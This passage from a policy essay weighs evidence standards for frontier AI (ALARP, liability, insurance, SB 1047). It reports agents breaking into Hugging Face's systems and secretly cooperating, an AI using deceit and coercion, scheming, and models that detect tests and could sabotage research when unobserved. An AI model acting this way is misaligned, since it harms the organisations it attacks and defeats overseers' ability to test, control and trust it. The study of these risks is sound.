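ALARP is hardest to apply to existential catastrophe, the harm that worries campaigners most. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, the severity of that risk "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could still deploy the model once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

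This doesn't follow if the severity is infinite, because no finite cost could be disproportionate to even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues also omit the upper limit on tolerable risk from this argument. Even when every further precaution is too expensive, an operator can't normally go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. HSE says that society regards the consequences of some risks as too extreme "however small the likelihood".

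A finite severity makes the test usable, but the spending it requires can still be very large. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, at £1.65 million each, then reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth £13.2 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £132 billion on a precaution that achieved this. For a reduction of one in a billion, the limit would be £132 million.

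The upper limit is much harder to extend to extinction. HSE's chemical guidance adapted the 50-death limit to other accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills twice as many people may happen only half as often. Purely as an illustration, the same proportion for 8 billion deaths gives

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

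or 1.25 in a trillion per year. To support such a figure with the rule of three, a developer would need about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe.

This limit is an extrapolation from HSE's figure, not HSE's limit for AI. The original figure came from one industrial area and is meant for large industrial sites, but the calculation applies it to an accident 160 million times as deadly. HSE didn't trust the figure even for dams. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, that natural risk alone is 8,000 times the calculated limit.

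HSE's limit for individuals would allow a much higher risk. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The limit for the public would then allow a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, 80 million times the previous figure. But HSE meant this limit for people who live near a particular hazard, and everyone on Earth is exposed to every frontier model. If ten developers each took a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, everyone's total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

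The individual limit is probably the better starting point, since it needs no extrapolation from 50 deaths to 8 billion. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is above 1 in 10,000, this limit alone puts AI development in the unacceptable region, and development could be permissible under ALARP only after extra precautions reduced the risk.

### Whether the risk has a probability at all

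Applying either limit requires an estimate of the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting more ordinary events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE's limit for the public lies between them.

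Narayanan and Kapoor would trust neither figure, since AI catastrophe has no track record and no precise model. Estimating its probability from past cases requires a reference class, meaning a group of similar cases to count. One could choose earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, or meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one, which have often ended badly for the less capable one. These classes suggest very different probabilities, and the data don't show which one AI belongs to. A model would avoid the choice of reference class, but it would have to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

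This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Police and insurers have records of cyberattacks, and developers can measure how often their safeguards fail. An analyst could try to break down the risk of a model escaping human control into smaller failures, as reactor analysts do for meltdowns, but would need the chance that a future model would try to escape. There is no known rate for that, so the analyst would have to guess, and the overall figure would be a guess too.

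If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can show whether the risk is above or below HSE's limit, or that a particular precaution is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a developer refuses to spend £100 million on stronger containment for its model. If the containment would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, it is worth £13 billion and the refusal is indefensible. With a reduction of one in a trillion, it is worth only about £13,000 and the refusal is sensible. A developer who says that nobody can know the probability cannot use this calculation to justify refusing to pay.

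Under ALARP, this uncertainty counts against the developer, because the developer bears the burden. When a hazard's probability is unknown, HSE's procedure is to concentrate on the consequences and, where the uncertainty is greatest, to assume that the event will happen. There must first be good reason to think that serious harm is possible, such as a resemblance to a known hazard or a sound theoretical explanation that has survived peer review. Sceptics can reasonably argue that theories of AI catastrophe don't meet this condition, which is a better argument for them than pointing to the missing probability. Researchers can test at least some of those theories by experiment.

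### What good practice could still require

HSE inspectors settle most cases by comparing a company's precautions with good practice, without calculating anything. Good practice means measures that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE expects companies to meet this standard whatever their own risk estimates show, so a machine needs its guard even if someone will use it for only a minute.

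When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects a company to follow whatever existing practice is relevant, look for further precautions, and adopt them unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Often common sense is enough to decide. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method for reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that the method reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If it is cheap and doesn't simply teach the model to hide its scheming better, a developer has no good reason to leave it out, and nobody needs to know the probability of extinction to see this. The developer would then have to consider what to do about the scheming that remains.

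AI companies couldn't define good practice by themselves. HSE warns that a practice may be inadequate even if every company in an industry follows it. But a precaution doesn't become compulsory just because a few cautious companies have adopted it. Someone with authority has to decide which precautions count as good practice, after hearing from developers and the people at risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI doesn't yet have the established regulations and standards that other industries use to decide this.

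Without numbers, an inspector can tell a developer to do more but will find it harder to say when the developer has done enough. A ban is still possible, because HSE can place an activity in the unacceptable region if nobody can find precautions they are confident would work. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen, because it vaporises so easily that employers struggled to protect their workers. Someone who wanted to ban a frontier model on these grounds would have to explain why the available safeguards can't be trusted, but wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The 1967 ban was also easier to justify because companies could use other chemicals. For many customers, the alternative to a new frontier model is last year's model, and a developer who wanted to release the new one would have to show what those customers would lose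 by keeping the old one.

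## Regulating after harm: liability and resilience

ALARP can require a company to justify its precautions before any accident happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask much less of the developer of a general-purpose model before release. They would rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Other opponents of approval regulation, which requires a regulator to accept the evidence before a product goes on sale, rely more on lawsuits.

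### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Factory owners got little extra output from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around production lines. Similarly, a survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

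Slow adoption would give governments time to notice harm and respond. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety by examining the model alone. A criminal could ask a chatbot for a friendly email to an accountant, then add a link that steals passwords. The chatbot can't tell this request from an honest one, and if it refused both, it would be useless for office work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. These defences also work against criminals who write their own emails.

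### Risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens described four approaches to governing new technologies, which Narayanan and Kapoor adopt. If a model were good at finding security flaws in hospital software, a regulator using risk analysis would estimate how likely and how bad an attack would be and set rules accordingly. Under precaution, the regulator would restrict the model while the danger remained uncertain. Under liability, the hospital would sue after an attack. Under resilience, the hospital would keep backups, repair its software quickly and practise working on paper.

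Marchant and Stevens class resilience as an ex post approach, although some of its measures, such as hospital backups, have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Unlike risk analysis and precaution, resilience does not require anyone to predict which model will cause damage or to show that a model will not. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because a system's risks are so hard to determine before people use it. They prefer liability, but with reservations, since victims may struggle to prove what caused their losses and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

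Much of what they recommend would be worthwhile whether or not they are right about AI. They want governments to fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, require reports of harmful incidents and build early warning systems. They also recommend, more cautiously, encouraging competition and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if somebody built one.

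A policy of resilience leaves the evidential standard incomplete, because it doesn't specify what a developer must show about its own model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by supporting transparency requirements for developers. But if a hospital's backups fail, resilience alone provides no grounds for making the developer pay.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three features of an extraordinary intervention. Such an intervention restricts people because of harm that the government expects but nobody has demonstrated. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such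 as a company whose product criminals misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. An intervention needn't have all three, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

They place voluntary evaluations before release relatively low on this scale and say these could help defenders prepare for new capabilities. They also consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention. Their main concern is licensing that would give officials continuing authority over which models companies may release.

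Drug approval shows that these marks don't rule out a stricter standard. It restricts companies before anyone has shown that a particular drug is harmful, but Congress established it by ordinary legislation, and a drug company is directly responsible for what is in its pills. If Congress passed a licensing law for AI, that law would also avoid the third mark. Whether it had the second would depend on the danger it addressed. A developer isn't directly responsible for a terrorist who misuses its model, but it is responsible for an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that escapes during the developer's own tests.

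### The case against restricting powerful models

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit who may have powerful AI "nonproliferation". Their main objection is that these policies can't work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can look for. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To maintain the restrictions, governments would have to keep extending them, perhaps to open-weight releases and even to the movement of researchers.

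They also point out that governments have tried to restrict dual-use software before. The American government controlled exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually removed most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Programs that find security flaws automatically are an even closer precedent. Anyone can download them, and some have for years worked at a scale no person could match. But defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so they made these programs standard tools.

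A delay of a few months can matter, so the argument from delay is less decisive than it seems. Suppose hospitals need ten months to repair a set of flaws, and attackers with a new model would cause $2 billion of damage a month until the repairs are done. If the developer gives only defenders access for the first four months, and the hospitals begin repairs at once, the total damage falls from $20 billion to $12 billion. If the hospitals do nothing in that time, the damage is still $20 billion and merely starts later. A temporary restriction is therefore much more valuable when defenders use the time to build resilience, which is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in evaluations before release.

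They acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, and they describe American policymaking as too slow and obstructed to do this well. They also count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But this leaves the hospital paying for defences against a danger that the developer increased, while the developer has no financial reason to reduce it. Liability is meant to provide that reason.

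### When lawsuits are enough

The usual test comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell. It identifies four factors that determine whether liability or prior regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

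Liability works well when a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, because the company can then choose the cheapest effective precautions. AI developers generally do know more, since they can examine their own models and records. But a developer may know less than an intelligence agency about who is trying to make a nerve agent, and neither may know how a new model will behave once millions of people use it.

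Liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that lawsuits over AI agents would most likely be negligence claims, in which victims would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer that finds a danger through testing has made that danger foreseeable, and the test results may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" given how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. Courts can reduce the problem by asking what the developer *should* have known, but a jury will find this harder to judge if nobody ran the tests.

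Another serious problem is that those responsible for harm may escape a lawsuit. The victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, expects that nobody will control or answer for some agents, according to Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. Even when the culprit is known, the evidence may belong to the company that caused the damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million in computing power (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

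Some developers also use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract doesn't bind third parties, so a hospital that hadn't signed it could still sue the developer.

Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts only deal with cases where someone claims harm, whereas a regulator must also review products that turn out to be safe. This matters a lot for the thousands of companies that use AI to write letters or sort photographs, but much less for frontier models, which only a few companies develop. If reviewing each of ten developers cost $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million, far less than the damage from a serious failure.

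Shavell's conditions therefore favour liability for common, traceable harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and prior regulation for rare disasters. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that neither liability nor regulation alone generally reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying. With both, a regulator could require the precautions it knows about, and liability could encourage those that only the developer knows about.

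Participants in the political debate often treat liability and regulation as alternatives. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to the investor Joe Lonsdale's use of liability as an argument against regulation, an argument Sacks had promoted. Shavell's analysis supports Marcus, because liability does little to prevent damage that a company couldn't afford to pay for.

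### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of causing a computer failure that does $1 trillion of damage. A containment system would halve the chance. On average, it would save

(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $1 trillion = $500 million.

If the system costs $200 million, it is clearly worth having. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the system saves the developer only

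(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $50 billion = $25 million.

A developer that cares only about money will therefore leave the system out, even if a court is certain to order it to pay. If victims had only a 50 per cent chance of winning, the developer's expected saving would fall to $12.5 million. Raising the possible damage to $10 trillion would make no difference to the developer, because it would be bankrupt either way. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof".

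This weakness is smaller for richer developers. A developer worth $600 billion would expect to save $300 million by installing the system, so it would install it. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to small companies with dangerous models. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that both liability and more open competition will make AI safer.

Compulsory insurance could help. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it to car insurance, which guarantees victims some compensation and rewards careful drivers with lower premiums. In the example above, though, the developer would need $400 billion of cover for the saving on a fairly priced premium to match the cost of the containment system. Insurers probably could not sell that much cover, or agree on a price for a disaster that has never happened.

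The American nuclear industry has a similar gap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the insurance available to the industry. This helps to compensate victims quickly, but the worst accident could cost far more than the insurance covers. Reactor operators also need a licence, so the precedent is better support for adding insurance to prior approval than for replacing prior approval with insurance.

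### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* compares an AI developer to the owner of a tiger, who must pay if the tiger bites a neighbour, however well trained it was. The editorial also cites law professor Bryan Choi's observation that lawmakers applied strict liability to early aviation.

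The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Victims would have to show that the developer's model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. This would help most when the damage is between $1 billion and what the developer can pay. Above that, strict liability has the same weakness as negligence, because the developer can't pay for all the damage. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a different bill, which could make companies civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

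Others would keep the negligence rule. An article in Lawfare argues that existing law can deal with AI agents after some adjustments, as it has with many earlier technologies. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that even product liability became less strict for design defects in 1998, when an influential guide for American judges advised weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* recommends "a negligence standard, not a perfection standard", since developers cannot make a model that is impossible to trick into misbehaving.

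Negligence law can still require more than common industry practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat unfit because it lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. Similarly, AI developers couldn't necessarily defend themselves by saying that none of their competitors had taken a precaution either.

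### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that he would apply strict liability to frontier developers, as the law does to people who keep wild animals. Under his proposal, courts would also award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, after "near misses" that could have been much worse.

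Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that resorts to deceit and coercion while working for a drug company, though neither the company nor the system's developer wanted this. The actual harm might be small, but a more cunning system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages do not cover that possibility.

Suppose a fault in a model creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a near miss that does $5 million of damage. It also creates a 1 in a million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe that no developer could pay for. A precaution costing $1 million a year would remove the fault. Ordinary damages would cost the developer only $50,000 a year on average (1/100 × $5 million), so it wouldn't bother. The catastrophe adds an expected loss of $10 million a year. To charge the developer for this through near misses, a court would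 have to add

$10 million ÷ (1/100) = $1 billion

to the damages for each one. The precaution would then be an obvious bargain.

This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, but the court would need to know the chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and if it were 1 in 10 million, it would be only $100 million. Opponents of prior regulation often say that nobody can estimate such probabilities, and a jury is unlikely to do better than a regulator. The award would also be 200 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, so Weil's proposal might need a change in the law.

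Developers could also respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer might train a model to stop making obvious threats while its tendency to deceive people remained. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would award more for near misses whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a court would have to estimate this as well. And if victims settle privately, as Tech Policy Press notes they may, no court sets an award.

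### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators had to choose between requiring evidence before an AI model's release and imposing liability afterwards. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

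An early version required a developer to write a safety plan before training a model. The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could sue over an inadequate plan even if no harm had occurred.

Critics said developers couldn't meet such a demand. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that it was impossible for every developer to predict every possible use of a model. LeCun warned that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop them from developing it. But the bill stated that the reasonable assurance it required didn't mean full or practical certainty, and it allowed reasonable risks.

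A better criticism is that developers couldn't tell when they had done enough. Nuclear operators also have to provide "reasonable assurance", but they can usually do so by complying with the NRC's detailed rules. California had no comparable rules for AI. Anthropic made a similar point in a July 2024 letter to Wiener, saying that the state was trying to enforce standards in advance while researchers were still working out best practices. It asked legislators to move from "pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. Companies would still publish safety plans, but the state would mostly penalise them after a catastrophe, and courts would consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether the company had been careful enough.

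Legislators adopted much of this in August. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so a developer could no longer lose a case just because its evidence of safety was weak. It would have to have done less than a careful developer would. They also stopped the state from seeking fines unless a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amended bill still required testing, a safety plan and outside audits. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

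Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September. Besides asking for better evidence, he objected that it singled out large models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. But he didn't reject the principle of regulating before harm occurs, since he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments, so changing one word in the standard was unlikely to satisfy them.

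### When nobody is left to sue

The main objection to regulating after harm is that some harm can't be undone. Compensation can't bring back the dead, and no courts would be left to award it if AI killed everyone. An economic model by Chen and colleagues suggests that higher liability for ordinary losses can discourage companies from giving AI products too much autonomy. It also suggests that regulation can work better than liability for extreme risks, where companies could never pay in full.

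Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safeguards would operate long before such a disaster, because organisations normally give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones reliably. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down, and nobody would put a similar system in charge of a power station. If a system did behave badly later, it would still face defences such as secure computer networks and human approval of important decisions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* agrees that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the measures needed are less sweeping than either side suggests.

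Under staged adoption, customers rather than a regulator demand evidence before use. A bank has a strong reason to test an AI agent before letting it move money, because the bank would bear any losses. It has less reason to worry about harm to strangers. Staged adoption also does little to prevent deliberate misuse, since attackers don't need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026.

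That summer, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests, before any customer could have decided how far to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, conceding that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now say companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and more investment in "AI control", meaning safeguards outside a model that limit what it can do even if it misbehaves.

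They still think the incidents support their view that trouble will appear gradually, because the agents were caught while they were bad at hiding and had done little serious damage. This is some evidence for gradual warning, but it comes only from failures that people noticed. If the first failure anyone noticed were already too large to reverse, lawsuits and lessons learned from it would come too late.

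## Features of AI said to justify stricter evidence

Lawsuits and lessons from accidents work well for products whose failures people can notice and repair. Supporters of stricter evidence say six features set AI apart from such products. Judged by inductive risk, a feature matters only if it changes how reliable the tests are, how bad a failure would be, or how much good a release would do. Each feature also has a counterpart in an older technology for which regulators have already decided what evidence to require.

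### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected when a car was on a test bench. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published results from portable instruments fitted to cars driven on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted using the software in 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The European Union, which was already developing a road test, made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Because road conditions vary, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, accepting a less precise test because it was closer to real driving.

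An AI model may also behave differently when tested, even if no engineer wrote code to make it do so. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that doesn't imply consciousness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were tests. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors.

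Those models were answering a direct question, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also counts how often models mention a possible test without being asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. By July 2026 the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 9.8 per cent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

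AISI attributes the low rate mainly to its more realistic test environments. The models' underlying ability to tell simulations from real sessions seems to be growing. In the April study, AISI showed models pairs of coding sessions, one real and one simulated, and the best model identified the simulation only 62 per cent of the time. In a similar comparison in July, Opus 5 scored 95 per cent. Better prompts explain some of the rise, but the older Opus 4.7 scored only 72 per cent with the same prompts. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Anthropic says that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model is significant and "not always verbalized". For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which found very few mentions in its own tests, treats the count as a lower bound.

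Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects 90 per cent of them. If a laboratory runs 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 of the results are evidence of how the model behaves in real use. By the rule of three, the laboratory can then rule out failure rates above 1 in 100, not above 1 in 1,000 as it thought. It also has no reliable way to identify those 300 tests.

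Nobody has shown that current models generally behave like this. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though they warn that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very unlikely to be caught. A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may misbehave when nothing real is at stake. But some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness changed models' behaviour on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

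Sceptics can reply that governments dealt with Volkswagen's cheating by improving the test, and that AI testers are doing the same. This is a good reply for ordinary tasks. But a road test is safe because a car that cheats for an afternoon does little harm. To find out whether a model would really sabotage research, a tester has to give it real research to sabotage. The subject of a simulation may reveal that it is a test, since models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in ordinary use. The closest equivalent to a road test is monitoring models in use. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. Such monitoring provides useful evidence, but only after people have started using the model.

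### Behaviour that no theory predicts

AI developers have no theory that reliably predicts what a model will do in an untested situation, whereas engineers can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand, using mechanics that has worked for thousands of others. Developers often can't explain what a model has already done, either. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 mentions that it is being tested less often than earlier models did, but that "it is unclear why". OpenAI trained some models to work together on shared tasks, then discovered agents secretly cooperating on tasks that it had set them separately. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it believes the training led to the secret cooperation, but it reached this conclusion only after the agents had caused serious trouble.

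Drug regulators don't require a theory of how a product works either, although a company does have to show that it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody explained how it relieved pain until 1971. The FDA approved metformin for diabetes in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

Drug trials can take the place of a theory because future patients' bodies work much like trial patients' bodies. The FDA also approves a particular molecule at particular doses, so a company that changes the molecule needs new evidence. AI users, by contrast, keep inventing new kinds of request, and developers replace their models every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than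 a few turns.

A sceptic could say that this was a failure of testing, which a longer test conversation would have exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that developers can examine the inside of a model. Anthropic's researchers did this with Mythos 5 and found signs that it internally represented some of its reckless actions as wrong while taking them. Such methods can help diagnose a fault but don't yet predict what a model will do in a new situation. A developer without a theory is therefore in much the same position as a drugmaker, except that the developer's test results go out of date faster and apply to fewer new cases.

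### Products with no fixed use

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain, a tax return or a failing marriage get none of the protections that apply when a doctor prescribes a drug for an unapproved use. The FDA approves a drug for named uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. In 2001 about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. Companies generally can't advertise these uses, a trained doctor has to judge whether the drug suits the patient, and the drug has already passed safety trials for at least one use.

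Supporters of stricter evidence argue that developers can't properly test a model for all its uses because they can't list them all. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 cover elections, eating disorders, biological weapons and much else, but Anthropic chose what to include. Success at one task may also be a poor guide to performance on another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge and lawyers need many other skills.

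Sceptics argue instead that because harm depends on the use, the evidence should come from whoever chooses that use, such as a hospital or bank. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. Similarly, regulators set safety rules for the lifts and surgical tools that contain electric motors, but they don't license the motors for every possible purpose.

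This argument is persuasive for a model that marks essays or approves loans, but less so for dangers that are present however a model is used. Anthropic, for example, assesses whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it decided that Opus 5 could not. A developer can assess this before any customer has access and without knowing how the model will be used, while a customer who wants help with sales letters has no reason to test for it.

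### Many copies of one fault

In March 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft, all with the same faulty software. The FAA let the aircraft carry passengers again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and the agency had required new training for pilots.

Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so they can fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different programs, and each program fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, and it can send its patients to another hospital. If all the hospitals use the same model, and its faults affect every copy at once, then on one day in 1,000 all the hospitals fail together and none can take another's patients. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is much greater.

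AI agents can also work together, which aircraft can't. About 700 agents, most of them apparently running on the same OpenAI model, joined July's attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. METR found that the agents shared discoveries and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

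Sceptics can point out that a single fault in ordinary software can also affect many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, and governments didn't respond by requiring licences for software updates. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also switch it off much faster than regulators can ground an airliner. But acting quickly doesn't always help. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and technicians still had to repair many of the computers by hand.

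If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can withdraw the model from use. A promise to fix problems later then offers little protection, because people can go on using the old version. The nearest counterpart may be the release of a new species. Australia introduced cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in its sugar cane, and it has never got rid of them. The country now requires anyone who wants to release an animal or insect for pest control to test whether it would attack other species. OpenAI expects that many models from outside the company, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the July incident.

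### Harm that nobody can undo

Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole or an exotic particle that would destroy the Earth. No regulator demanded proof that this was impossible. CERN asked a group of physicists to review the danger, and they argued that cosmic rays had already caused collisions at least as energetic. They estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 of the collider's programmes without destroying it. The products of cosmic-ray collisions mostly fly off into space, whereas some of the collider's might stay, so physicists also considered dense stars that would have stopped such particles and that still exist.

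Such an argument might itself contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the overall chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

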